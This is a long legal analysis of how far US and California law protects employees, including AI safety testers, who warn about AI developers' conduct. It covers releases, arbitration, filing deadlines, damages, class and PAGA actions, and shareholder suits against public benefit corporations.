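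Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at a San Diego bank, gave regulators information about suspected wrongdoing. The bank sued him for taking confidential files, some of which he had emailed to his mother. In 2017 a federal judge refused to throw out his defence that public policy protected him, because a jury could find that he had acted reasonably in taking the files. In 2022 a jury awarded him $1.5 million in his own suit against the bank.

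The trade secret immunity does not always end a countersuit early. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance manager carried boxes of documents out of the office and gave them to his lawyer. He argued that the immunity covered him. The judge refused to dismiss the insurer's claim without evidence of what the documents contained and how the manager meant to use them, and ordered him to return them in the meantime. The immunity also does not excuse unlawful access, such as a tester opening files without authorisation.

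Taking documents can reduce what an employee recovers, even if the employer never sues over them. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a newspaper's employee had copied confidential papers because she feared losing her job. The U.S. Supreme Court let her discrimination claim continue, but held that if an employer later discovers misconduct serious enough for dismissal, it generally does not have to rehire the employee or pay wages for the period after the discovery. A tester who notes a document's title and location, so that a lawyer can later demand it from the developer, runs much less risk than one who copies a shared drive.

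### What a release can sign away

A release normally covers every claim the employee has against the company up to the day they sign. It can include claims the employee does not know about, if the employee waives a section of California's Civil Code that would otherwise preserve those claims. A dismissed tester who signs a release for severance pay will probably lose any *Tameny* claim and any claim under sections 1102.5 and 1107.1, however strong the evidence of retaliation.

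Some rights generally survive:

- The employee can still sue over anything the company does after they sign, such as defaming them to a new employer.
- California does not let an employer demand a release in exchange for wages it plainly owes.
- The employee can still report to the SEC and collect an award.
- A release signed before a *qui tam* suit usually does not prevent it if the government did not know about the fraud. The Ninth Circuit ruled this way in *Green v. Northrop* (1995), because such releases would otherwise keep fraud hidden. Two years later, in *Hall v. Teledyne Wah Chang*, it enforced a release where the government had already investigated the allegations.
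- An employee's release does not bind the Attorney General, who can still sue the developer over the same events.

Federal law gives employees aged 40 or over at least 21 days to consider a release of age discrimination claims, and another seven days after signing to revoke it. The seven days OpenAI allowed in its offers would have been too short for such a release.

OpenAI's exit agreement was a general release of legal claims that also banned criticism of the company. In its memo, as NBC Los Angeles describes it, OpenAI gave up its rights over equity, disparagement and soliciting its staff. It did not offer to give employees back their legal claims. A court can strike out a void clause and enforce the rest, so someone who signed in 2023 may now be free to criticise OpenAI but unable to sue it for retaliation before they signed.

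The employee would have two good arguments against the release. The first is that OpenAI arguably gave no consideration by letting people keep equity that already belonged to them. OpenAI could reply that its corporate documents had always allowed it to cancel the equity, so giving up that power was worth something. The second is economic duress. In *Rich & Whillock v. Ashton Development* (1984), a builder owed a small excavation company about $72,000 and offered $50,000, take it or leave it. The company faced ruin and signed a release, which a California appeal court refused to enforce. A well-paid researcher with other job offers would find it harder to prove they had no real choice.

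### Arbitration and its exceptions

An arbitration agreement moves a dispute from a judge and jury to a private decision-maker, whom the parties usually choose from a list. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes such agreements enforceable unless the employee has a defence that would defeat any contract, such as fraud or extreme unfairness. In *Circuit City v. Adams* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the act covers almost all employment contracts, except those of transport workers.

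An arbitration agreement can still apply years after an employee leaves. Cristina Balan, an engineer, said that Tesla forced her to resign in 2014 after she raised safety concerns about the Model S. In 2017 a Tesla spokesperson publicly accused her of secretly recording colleagues, and she sued for defamation. The Los Angeles Times' *No public trial for former Tesla engineer* (2021) reports that the Ninth Circuit sent the case to arbitration because the accusation related to her employment, even though Tesla made the accusation more than three years after she left.

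The main exception for whistleblowers is in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Since 2010 an employer has been unable to enforce an agreement, signed before a dispute arose, to arbitrate a retaliation claim under section 806. But courts have read this exception narrowly:

- It does not cover other claims in the same case. In *Santoro v. Accenture* (2014), a federal appeals court sent an employee's other claims to arbitration even though the agreement had no exception for Sarbanes-Oxley.
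- It does not cover Dodd-Frank's separate retaliation claim, according to *Khazin v. TD Ameritrade* (2014).

Suppose xAI now dismisses an engineer who warned both that SpaceX had misled investors and that Grok could help people make weapons. If the engineer had signed a typical arbitration agreement, the claim about investors could go to court while the claim about weapons, under section 1107.1, went to an arbitrator, although both arose from the same dismissal. The judge might pause the court case until the arbitrator had decided.

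Section 1107.1 does not mention arbitration, and California probably could not add an effective ban. The state tried in 2019 to stop employers from making arbitration agreements a condition of employment, but in *Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2023) the Ninth Circuit held that federal law overrides the ban. Only Congress can clearly exempt safety retaliation claims from arbitration, and the pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do so for claims brought under it. The EU's whistleblower directive already forbids member states to let an arbitration agreement waive the rights it creates.

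California can still require arbitration to be fair. In *Armendariz v. Foundation Health* (2000), its Supreme Court required a neutral arbitrator, adequate access to evidence, a written decision and the same remedies as in court. The employer must also pay any costs that the employee would not face in court. The court extended these conditions to *Tameny* claims in *Little v. Auto Stiegler* (2003). An employee can also ask a judge for a temporary injunction if waiting for the arbitrator would make a later award useless, so section 1107.1's generous rules on injunctions may still help.

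For people who work through staffing agencies, the duty to arbitrate can depend on who signed the agreement. In *Toothman v. Redwood Toxicology Laboratory* (2026), a California appeal court held that a worker whose contract was with a placement agency did not have to arbitrate claims against the company where she worked, according to the law firm Proskauer's *O’Dell v. Aya Healthcare Servs., Inc., 171 F.4th 1173 (9th Cir. 2026)* (2026). A red-teamer whom an agency places with a developer might be able to make the same argument.

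### How eight SpaceX engineers stayed in court

The other important exception is the Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act, which took effect on 3 March 2022. It lets a person who alleges sexual harassment or assault choose to go to court despite an arbitration agreement.

In June 2022 a group of SpaceX engineers circulated a letter urging executives to distance the company from Elon Musk's posts on Twitter, some of them sexual, and to enforce its policy against harassment. SpaceX dismissed four of the engineers the next day, and four more within weeks. All eight had signed arbitration agreements. They sued in June 2024 for retaliation, wrongful termination, harassment and discrimination, and SpaceX asked the court to send the case to arbitration.

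SpaceX argued that the exception applied only if the harassment allegations were strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument 2–1 on 10 November 2026. Employees only have to describe conduct they assert is sexual harassment, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Pleading Standard Test for EFAA Arbitration Exception*. The court also held that firing someone for opposing such conduct is related closely enough for the exception to apply. Following its August 2026 decision in *Ding v. Structure Therapeutics, Inc*, it kept each engineer's entire case in court, not just the harassment claims.

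The dissenting judge, Eric Tung, warned that employees could now avoid arbitration by saying "the magic words", International Business Times UK reports. The concern is reasonable because one weak harassment allegation can keep a whole case in court. But SpaceX can still ask the trial judge to dismiss the harassment claims, and lawyers who make baseless allegations risk sanctions.

If the engineers' letter had criticised the safety of SpaceX's rockets instead, they would have had no exception to rely on and would have had to go to arbitration, even if a failure could have killed people. The same would be true of a letter from xAI employees about bioweapons. The date of the dismissals also mattered. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *Combs v. Netflix* that the act does not cover disputes that arose and claims that accrued before it took effect, according to Mayer Brown's *Ninth Circuit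 Issues First Decision Interpreting the Ending Forced Arbitration Act* (2026). SpaceX dismissed the engineers only about three months after the act took effect.

The result is hard to justify as safety policy. If a developer dismisses two testers for the same warning, and one also has a related harassment complaint, that tester can take the entire case to a jury while the other must go to arbitration.

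### Arbitration compared with court

| | Court | Arbitration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secrecy | Filings and trials are usually public | Most agreements require privacy |
| Precedent | Published appeal decisions guide later cases | An award does not bind other employees' cases |
| Speed | Often several years to a trial | Often about a year to a decision |
| Cost to the employee | A small filing fee, but long preparation | The employer pays the arbitrator, and preparation is usually shorter |
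| Legal mistakes | Either side can appeal | Courts rarely overturn an award |

Of arbitration's features, secrecy probably matters most for safety. The public knows what Devin Kim says happened at xAI because he filed a complaint in court. If he had begun in arbitration, his account of Grok's safeguards might never have become public. California requires arbitration companies to publish basic data about employment cases, including the employer's name and the result, but not what the employee was warning about. Court settlements are often confidential too, so the difference is smaller when a case settles, but by then the complaint is normally public.

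Arbitration also gives courts fewer chances to interpret new laws. Nobody yet knows how much responsibility for safety makes someone a covered employee under section 1107.1. An arbitrator could answer that question sensibly for one tester without helping the next. In *O'Dell v. Aya Healthcare* (2026), the Ninth Circuit reversed a trial judge who had used a handful of arbitration rulings to invalidate the arbitration agreements of hundreds of other employees. If most developers require arbitration, courts may take many years to settle what SB 53's whistleblower section means.

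Courts will not usually set aside an arbitration award just because the arbitrator misread the law. *9th Circ. Backs Tesla In Challenge To Race Bias Arbitration* (Berg, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected a former Tesla employee's challenge to the company's arbitration win in a race discrimination case, finding that he had not met the "high bar" for overturning it.

Employers have a good case for arbitration on speed and cost. Alexander Colvin, a scholar of labour relations, studied employment cases that the American Arbitration Association handled from 2003 to 2007. Those that went to a hearing took about a year on average, and the arbitration fees, which the employer nearly always paid, averaged about $11,000. Employees won about 21% of the cases that ended in an award, a lower rate than studies have found in court trials. The cases that reach a hearing may differ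 from those that reach a jury, so the lower rate does not prove that arbitrators favour employers. The figures are also old, and few of those employees had jobs like a frontier researcher's.

The speed advantage disappears if the parties fight over where the case should be heard. The SpaceX engineers lost their jobs in 2022 and sued in 2024, and by November 2026 no court had tested their allegations.

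AI developers can also argue that attackers could learn how to defeat a safeguard from a public trial about its failure, and that an arbitrator with technical experience might understand the evidence better than a jury. Judges can seal sensitive documents, and the federal trade secret statute requires them to protect trade secrets in cases brought under it. But they are reluctant to close a whole trial, so a developer cannot be sure in advance what will stay private.

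A developer can give up arbitration voluntarily. In 2019, Google stopped requiring employees to arbitrate disputes with the company, after thousands had walked out over its handling of sexual harassment. Other developers could do the same for safety retaliation claims alone, and ask judges to seal the technical evidence.

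## Deadlines, evidence and money in an individual claim

A tester with a good retaliation claim can lose it by filing late. The shortest deadline is about six months, and a dismissed employee may spend much of that time looking for work or negotiating severance pay.

### Time limits and first steps

The last column of the table applies each limit to an employee who, like Devin Kim, was dismissed by a developer on 15 September 2025 and sued on 9 June 2026, 267 days later.

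| Claim | Time limit | First step | Position on 9 June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | 180 days | Complaint to the Labor Department | Closed since 14 March 2026 |
| Dodd-Frank | Three years is the safe assumption | Written report to the SEC before any retaliation, then a suit in federal court | Closed unless the employee had already written to the SEC |
| Labor Code 1102.5, damages | Probably three years | Suit | Open until September 2028 |
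| Labor Code 1102.5, civil penalty | Probably one year | Suit, or complaint to the Labor Commissioner | Open until September 2026 |
| Labor Code 1107.1 | None stated; probably three years | Suit, with a request for an injunction | Never available, because it took effect in January 2026 |
| Public policy claim (California) | Two years | Suit | Open until September 2027 |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Two years | Suit | Open until September 2027, for a job in New York |

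Kim had missed only the Sarbanes-Oxley deadline. Complaints under that law go to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department. According to OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, the 180 days run from the violation or from the date the employee became aware of it. Kim lost nothing by missing this deadline, because xAI did not yet belong to a public company. If the AI Whistleblower Protection Act had been in force, its 90-day limit, borrowed from aviation law, would have expired on 14 December 2025.

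Dodd-Frank's deadline for suing is confusingly worded. The text on GovInfo rules out a suit more than six years after the violation, or more than three years after the employee knew or should have known the important facts, and adds an absolute limit of ten years. The ten-year limit would be pointless if nobody could sue after six. An employee who learns of a dismissal the day it happens should plan on three years.

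California's two whistleblower sections contain no deadline for suing, so courts borrow general ones. A plaintiff has three years to sue over "a liability created by statute, other than a penalty or forfeiture" (quoted by the law firm Littler), and usually one year to sue for a penalty. In *Pineda v. Bank of America*, the Supreme Court of California allowed three years to sue for the penalty that employers owe for paying final wages late, because the statute ties that penalty's deadline to the one for the wages. Section 1102.5 has no similar wording, so the limit for its penalty is probably one year.

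Some employers argue that asking for the penalty puts the whole claim under the one-year limit. One did so in a Los Angeles case before Judge Hernandez (2024), where the employee had sued sixteen months after losing his job. The Ninth Circuit (2025) rejected this argument for compensatory damages. State judges do not have to follow a federal court's reading of California law, so suing within a year is still safer. *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, a law firm's guide, also gives a one-year deadline for an optional complaint to the Labor Commissioner.

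The time limit on a claim can start to run before the employee's last day. Under *Delaware State College v. Ricks* (1980), a federal time limit generally runs from the day the employer gives notice of dismissal, even if the job continues for months. The time limit for California's public policy claim runs from the end of the job, according to *Romano v. Rockwell International* (1996). Severance talks do not usually pause either time limit unless the employer agrees to that in writing.

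OpenAI dismissed Wang, Korbak and Balesni in September 2026, so they have until about September 2027 to seek the penalty, September 2028 to bring a public policy claim and September 2029 to seek damages under section 1102.5.

### The evidence that decides a claim

A dated, written warning is the best starting point because it shows what the employee reported and when. A warning such as "Our framework requires this evaluation before release, and nobody has run it" identifies a possible breach of SB 53, whereas "I'm uneasy about this launch" proves little. A claim fails if the only evidence of a warning is a disputed conversation, or if the first clear warning came after managers had decided to dismiss the employee. A vague warning causes a further problem in a public policy case, because the judge has to tell the jury which policy the employer violated (Judicial Council of California, *CACI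 No. 2430. Wrongful Discharge in Violation of Public Policy*, 2025).

Employees often lose access to their work accounts on the day they lose their jobs, so it is risky for them to keep their only notes there or on a company laptop. The SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* (2024) describes a company whose co-founder cut off an employee's access after he said the company was overstating its number of paying customers. Someone then used passwords saved on the employee's work laptop to open his personal email and Dropbox accounts. A dated note kept at home is safer, provided it contains no company secrets.

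The employee must also show that the warning went to a recipient listed in the statute, and that the people behind the dismissal knew or suspected that the employee had reported something. In *Morgan v. Regents of the University of California* (2000), an employee lost because he could not show that the managers who declined to rehire him knew about his earlier grievance. But in *Reeves v. Safeway Stores* (2004), a California appeal court held that an employer could be liable if a supervisor with a retaliatory motive had started the process, even if the manager who signed the dismissal did not know about the report.

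Anonymous reporting makes it harder to prove that the employer knew who made the report. A tester who loses their job after using SB 53's anonymous channel has to show that the developer worked out, or at least suspected, who they were. Suspicion can be enough under section 1102.5. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2023) covers employees who the employer believed had made a disclosure or might make one.

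Timing helps a plaintiff most when the dismissal quickly follows the warning. The 90-day presumption of retaliation is in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, not in section 1102.5, so plaintiffs have good reason to cite both. The presumption probably does not help someone who reported only a danger under section 1107.1, because that section is not in any of the chapters section 98.6 lists. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court thought a 20-month gap between a complaint and a transfer suggested no connection at all. It also held that an employer can go ahead with a decision it was already considering when it learned of the complaint.

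The employer's stated reason often decides the case, because the employer can win by proving that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Poor performance reviews from before the employee's safety warning are strong evidence for the employer. If the reviews were good until the warning, or managers keep changing their explanation, a jury may conclude that the stated reason is false.

Employees can challenge the company's stated reason for dismissing them by showing that colleagues did the same thing and kept their jobs. The claim weakens if the colleagues had different duties or cleaner records, or if the company also dismissed people who had never reported anything.

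Statistics can support a claim when a developer dismisses many people at once. Suppose it lays off 40 of its 400 employees, including three of the four who signed an internal safety warning. If it had chosen the 40 at random, the chance of picking at least three of those four would be about 1 in 290. The developer might still have an innocent explanation, such as that all four worked on a project it had cancelled.

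### What a successful claim is worth

In a hypothetical case, a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion dismisses a tester for reporting a missing evaluation, and the tester wins a judgment exactly two years later.

- The tester earned a salary of $350,000.
- After nine months without work, the tester found a job that pays $280,000.
- The tester lost $1.2 million in unvested shares, valued at their price on the day of the dismissal. All of them would have vested within the two years.
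- Shares worth $200,000 vested at the new job in the same period.
- The tester's legal fees came to $500,000.

The tester would have earned $700,000 in salary over the two years but earned $350,000 (15 months at $280,000 a year), so the lost salary is $350,000. The lost equity is $1 million.

| | Ordinary back pay | Double back pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salary only | $350,000 | $700,000 |
| Salary and equity | $1.35 million | $2.7 million |
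| Salary only, plus fees | $850,000 | $1.2 million |
| Salary and equity, plus fees | $1.85 million | $3.2 million |

Dodd-Frank doubles the back pay "otherwise owed", which suggests that the court subtracts the new earnings before doubling, as the table does. The table leaves out interest, future losses, and the distress and punitive damages that California law sometimes allows.

California's civil penalty would add at most $10,000, which the statute directs to the employee, according to FindLaw. A breach of section 98.6 can bring another $10,000, according to the version of the bill on LegiPlex. This developer takes in $10,000 about every 16 seconds, and $3.2 million in about 84 minutes. Even for a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for a large developer, $3.2 million is less than two and a half days' revenue. A claim of this size could matter to the manager who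 has to explain it, but it is unlikely to outweigh the commercial value of releasing an important model sooner.

A dismissed employee has to make a reasonable effort to find similar work, and the court subtracts what they earn or could have earned. Researchers who are easiest to hire therefore have the smallest claims for lost salary. If the tester had found an equally well-paid job after two weeks, the lost salary would be about $13,500, or $27,000 doubled. Employees do not have to accept an inferior job. In *Parker v. Twentieth Century-Fox* (1970), the actor Shirley MacLaine recovered her fee for a cancelled musical even though she had turned down the studio's offer of a western.

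Other whistleblowers cannot find work in their field at all. GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, cites a specialist who considers blacklisting more harmful than retaliation in the current job. California makes it a crime for a former employer to use misrepresentation to keep someone from getting a new job, and the victim can sue for triple damages. But quiet warnings between managers are hard to prove, and a former employer can lawfully give an honest reference when asked.

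### Why equity is hard to value

Dismissed researchers' largest loss is often equity, because developers pay them partly in shares that vest over several years, and dismissal stops the vesting. A new job soon replaces much of the salary, but the new employer's shares may be worth far less.

A private developer's shares have no market price. A court might use the price from the last funding round, but investors often buy shares with special rights that make them more valuable than an employee's. The price can also change a lot before the judgment. The $1.2 million stake in the example would be worth $3.6 million if the shares had tripled in value by then, or $600,000 if they had halved. In *Greene v. Safeway Stores* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld an award that included the later rise in value of share options that an executive had cashed in after his dismissal. An AI developer would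 argue for the price on the day of the dismissal, particularly if the shares had risen since.

The court also has to decide whether the tester would have stayed until the shares vested. An at-will employee could have resigned or lost the job for a lawful reason. If the court put the chance of staying at 70%, it might reduce the $1.2 million to $840,000.

It is also uncertain whether unvested shares count as pay. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that a stockbroker who resigned before his shares vested had not earned them, so the company did not owe them as wages. A developer could cite that decision to argue against doubling the value of the equity, and the tester could respond that Schachter chose to leave. In the example, $2 million depends on whether the shares count as pay. Reinstatement with the original vesting schedule would avoid much of the dispute,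 but only if the tester can still work for the developer.

### How often claimants succeed

The best figures come from the Labor Department, which handles complaints under more than twenty federal whistleblower laws. The table totals the outcomes OSHA reported for fiscal years 2018 to 2023. A merit finding means investigators found reasonable cause to believe the employer had retaliated.

| Law | Outcomes | Merit finding | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn or taken to court |
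| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | 803 | 9 (1.1%) | 156 (19.4%) | 466 (58.0%) | 172 (21.4%) |
| Aviation safety | 484 | 13 (2.7%) | 81 (16.7%) | 330 (68.2%) | 60 (12.4%) |
| Nuclear safety | 159 | 2 (1.3%) | 43 (27.0%) | 91 (57.2%) | 23 (14.5%) |
| All laws | 19,003 | 203 (1.1%) | 4,570 (24.0%) | 10,808 (56.9%) | 3,422 (18.0%) |

An employee who files a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint is therefore far more likely to settle than to receive a merit finding. According to OSHA, merit findings were a little more common from 2008 to 2018, when they made up 559 of 30,485 outcomes (1.8%) under all the laws.

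The table does not show how many complaints were justified. Many dismissed complaints may have been late or not covered by the law, and some employees who took their cases to court may have won. GAO counts settlements as positive outcomes, but a settlement can range from a neutral reference to a large payment. None of the figures cover suits under California law.

The figures are also old. OSHA updated its entry in the federal data catalogue in March 2026, but the entry still links to the 2023 statistics. *Conn Maciel Carey's Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the agency's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, when the agency received 3,352 complaints. New complaints per employee rose from about 22 to 29. The agency has proposed moving 38 of those staff to a new office that would handle Sarbanes-Oxley and most of the other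 laws.

Employees cannot count on the SEC to sue for them. According to GAO, the SEC brought only five enforcement actions for retaliation between the start of its whistleblower programme and November 2024, and it has no power to reverse a dismissal.

#### The study of 30 whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, by Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker, looks at what happened to whistleblowers. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries.

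In the study, 17 of the 30 whistleblowers (57%) faced retaliation, or 20 (67%) if three unclear cases are included. Between six and nine lost their jobs unjustly. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 13 to 17, but had a positive effect for at least five.

The 30 whistleblowers are well-known people whose reports eventually succeeded, and 43% of the cases concerned government bodies. The sample therefore supports only the claim that prominent whistleblowers often suffer for speaking up. Even if it were a random sample of all whistleblowers, the true rate of retaliation could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 81% (the range covered by the 95% confidence intervals for 17 and 20 cases out of 30).

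The study also provides little evidence about the chance of winning a lawsuit. Only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, and only one of those four, the former Boeing quality manager John Barnett, filed a retaliation claim. His claim was still pending seven years later, when he died in March 2024.

### What winning changes

Winning would compensate the tester in the example but would not make the developer run the missing evaluation. A reinstated tester might be able to raise the problem again, but the developer would still decide what the tester works on. Under section 1107.1, as published on FindLaw, even an employee with a temporary injunction can lose their job for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim.

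A settlement can do more for safety because the parties can agree to terms a judge would not order. The tester could accept $200,000 less in return for a promise to run the evaluation and publish the result, and could sue if the developer broke that promise. If the claim had started at the Labor Department, the settlement would also have to leave the tester free to report to the government. GAO says OSHA will not close a complaint if the settlement restricts that right.

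## Enforcement by groups, shareholders and public prosecutors

Shareholders, public prosecutors and groups of employees can sometimes win changes that a single employee's retaliation claim cannot, but someone other than the insider often decides whether a case goes ahead.

| Route | Who decides to sue | What they must prove | What they can win | The insider's role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
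| Federal labour law | The labour board's general counsel | Punishment for joint action over working conditions | Reinstatement and back pay | Files the charge and gives evidence |
| Class action | Named plaintiffs, with a judge's approval | A wrong common to the whole class | Damages, an injunction | Named plaintiff or class member |
| California's Private Attorneys General Act | An employee who suffered the violation | A breach of the Labor Code | Penalties, mostly for the state; an injunction | Plaintiff |
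| Shareholder suit over public benefit | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Directors failed to balance the required interests | An order; sometimes money for the company | Shareholder or witness |
| Public prosecution | The Attorney General or a local prosecutor | Unfair competition or a public nuisance | An injunction, penalties, surrender of profits | Witness |

### Employees acting together

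The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer could not fire seven machinists for walking out of a freezing workshop.

Someone who acts alone usually has no such protection. Kenneth Prill, a truck driver, refused to drive a truck with faulty brakes and asked a state agency to inspect it. In *Meyers Industries* (1986), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled against him because he had acted only for himself. A tester who acts alone in sending managers a memo about a missing evaluation is in the same position, but one who passes on a complaint that several colleagues share has a stronger claim to protection.

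The complaint also has to concern the employees' interests as employees. Workers at a group of sandwich shops in Minnesota wanted paid sick leave, and put up posters suggesting that customers might be eating food made by sick staff. In *MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB* (2017), a federal appeals court held that the posters attacked the product so harshly that the workers lost their protection. A public letter warning that a developer's models could kill people would face the same objection, and it would have less to do with working conditions than the posters did. Testers would have a stronger case if they complained that managers gave them two days for a two-week evaluation and expected them to sign the result. That complaint concerns their workload and the professional blame they could face, even though it also reveals a danger.

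The act excludes independent contractors and supervisors. A supervisor is anyone with authority to use independent judgement in decisions such as hiring employees, disciplining them or assigning their work. The head of an evaluation team may therefore have no protection for a protest that the rest of the team can safely join.

Employees cannot take these claims to court themselves. They must file a charge with the Board within six months, and its general counsel decides whether to prosecute. No judge can review a decision not to. The eight SpaceX engineers who criticised Elon Musk's posts also filed charges with the Board. Its prosecutors took up their case in January 2024, and SpaceX sued the next day, arguing that the Board's structure was unconstitutional. A federal appeals court blocked the proceedings in August 2025. The Board dropped the case in early 2026 because it considered SpaceX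 to be covered by the separate labour law for airlines and railways.

A union could get more protection by contract, such as a rule that the company needs good cause to dismiss anyone, or a right for testers to refuse to sign an evaluation they consider inadequate. It could enforce either through arbitration. But an employer generally does not have to bargain over what it sells or when.

### Class actions

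A class action lets a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone a defendant has wronged in the same way. The class must be too large for its members to sue together conveniently, and their claims must share a question that the court can answer for all of them at once.

Retaliation claims rarely suit class actions. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue as a class over pay and promotion, because thousands of managers had made the decisions for different reasons. A court hearing safety retaliation claims has to ask what each employee reported, who knew about it and why the company dismissed that person. The claimants are also few enough to sue together without forming a class, as the SpaceX engineers did.

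Disputes over standard contracts are better suited to class actions. If a developer made 500 departing employees sign the same unlawful gag clause, a judge could decide for all of them whether it was void. But many arbitration agreements also forbid class actions. The Supreme Court upheld such terms in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), rejecting the employees' argument that suing together was concerted activity protected by labor law.

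Investors in a listed developer are better placed than its employees to bring a class action about safety. If the company lies about its safeguards and the share price falls when the truth comes out, everyone who bought at the inflated price has much the same claim. Congress requires these investors to give detailed evidence of intent before demanding the company's documents, so their lawyers often look for former employees willing to describe what managers knew. Helping these lawyers is risky because neither of California's whistleblower sections lists investors' private lawyers as protected recipients.

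### California's Private Attorneys General Act

The Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA) lets an employee sue for civil penalties that the state could have claimed under the Labor Code. The plaintiff must first notify the state's labour agency and the employer, and give the agency time to take the case. Section 1102.5 is on PAGA's list of enforceable provisions. Section 1107.1 has no penalty of its own, but PAGA's default penalty for such Labor Code provisions should apply.

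PAGA does not apply to SB 53's duties to publish a framework and follow it, because those duties are in the Business and Professions Code. It also generally does not apply to a failure to post a notice, so an employee probably could not use it against a developer that never told covered employees about their rights.

A 2024 reform raised the employees' share of PAGA penalties from 25% to 35%, with the state taking the rest. On a $10,000 penalty for one act of retaliation, an employee would keep $3,500 under PAGA. Claiming the penalty directly under section 1102.5 should be worth more, because that section awards it to the victim.

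The act is more useful against a policy that affects many people. Suppose a developer's contracts forbid 400 covered employees to report catastrophic dangers to the Attorney General. At the default rate of $100 per employee for each pay period, a year of 26 pay periods would bring:

- Total: 400 × 26 × $100 = $1.04 million
- State's share: $676,000
- Employees' share: $364,000, or $910 each

A judge can reduce these amounts, and the 2024 reform caps them at 15% for an employer that had already taken all reasonable steps to comply. The reform also lets judges issue injunctions, so the plaintiff could ask for an order removing the clause, which would matter more than the $910. The plaintiff must have personally suffered the violation.

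Employees used PAGA this way in *Doe v. Google* (2020), challenging confidentiality rules that allegedly stopped them from reporting wrongdoing, among other things. A California appeal court let the case continue, and Google later settled for $27 million. PAGA also offers a partial way around arbitration. Under *Adolph v. Uber* (2023), an employee who must arbitrate their own part of a PAGA claim can still seek penalties in court for violations against colleagues.

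### Suing as a shareholder

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations, for-profit companies that must also serve a stated public purpose. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance three things: the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long term benefit of humanity", as quoted in CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*

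Only shareholders can enforce this duty, so members of the public cannot sue over a breach even if a model harms them. Shareholders usually sue through a derivative suit, which they bring on the company's behalf, normally against its directors. Section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own, between them, at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and shares worth $2 million.

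Anthropic's listing on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 therefore made a suit far easier to start. The offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including options and restricted stock, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). Section 367 counts only outstanding shares, which were worth about $1.1 trillion, so the 2% test alone would have required a holding of about $22 billion. The alternative test requires only $2 million, or 20,583 shares at the first day's closing price of about $97.17, reported in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

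Some employees probably hold $2 million in stock, since The Paypers expected the listing to create thousands of paper millionaires among current and former staff. Twenty people with $100,000 each could also combine their shares to reach that amount. Unvested shares and unexercised options would not count, because the employee does not yet own the stock. Jacob Coxon, who resigned two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, could not count any shares from that grant. Anthropic also planned a Class E stock for employees, but its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that stock no economic rights, so it is unlikely to help anyone reach $2 million.

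OpenAI has not listed its shares, so its employees still need the full 2%. At the $1.25 trillion valuation it was reportedly seeking, that stake would be worth about $25 billion.

#### What the directors can answer

A tester who meets the threshold still has to satisfy the ordinary rules for derivative suits. The tester must generally have owned shares when the directors made the decision, and must keep some until the case ends. A tester whose first shares vested in March could not challenge a release the board approved in January. Before suing, the tester must also ask the board to act, or show in detail that asking would be futile because at least half the directors could not judge the matter impartially.

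The directors' main defence is section 365(b), which treats them as having met their duties if their decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes this as a statutory version of the business judgment rule, under which courts normally leave honest business decisions alone.

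Delaware's Court of Chancery first applied the defence in a written decision in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* in July 2026. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, was short of cash. A committee of independent directors accepted a deal that let two of the company's lenders raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders complained that the committee had not looked hard enough for a better offer. They lost before trial because, as Morrison Foerster (2026) explains, they had to plead facts that overcame the defence, and their complaint concerned only the shareholders' money and did not mention students or the company's public benefit.

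A tester could avoid that mistake by describing the people a model might harm. The best argument would be that the directors were uninformed, for example because they approved a release believing someone had run an evaluation when nobody had. An insider may be the only shareholder who knows this. But Morrison Foerster think the court's reasoning might let directors escape liability by showing that they considered any one of the three interests. A board could then discuss revenue and ignore safety without being liable, so the balancing duty would require little. The firm warns boards not to rely on this reading, and the facts of *Drakes Landing* did not require the court to go that far.

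SB 53 requires large developers to pass reports from their anonymous channel to their directors every quarter. This complicates the argument, because if a tester's warning reached the board and the directors released the model anyway, they can say they made an informed decision. The tester has a better case if managers kept the warning from the directors. In many companies there may be no board decision to challenge, because executives approve releases.

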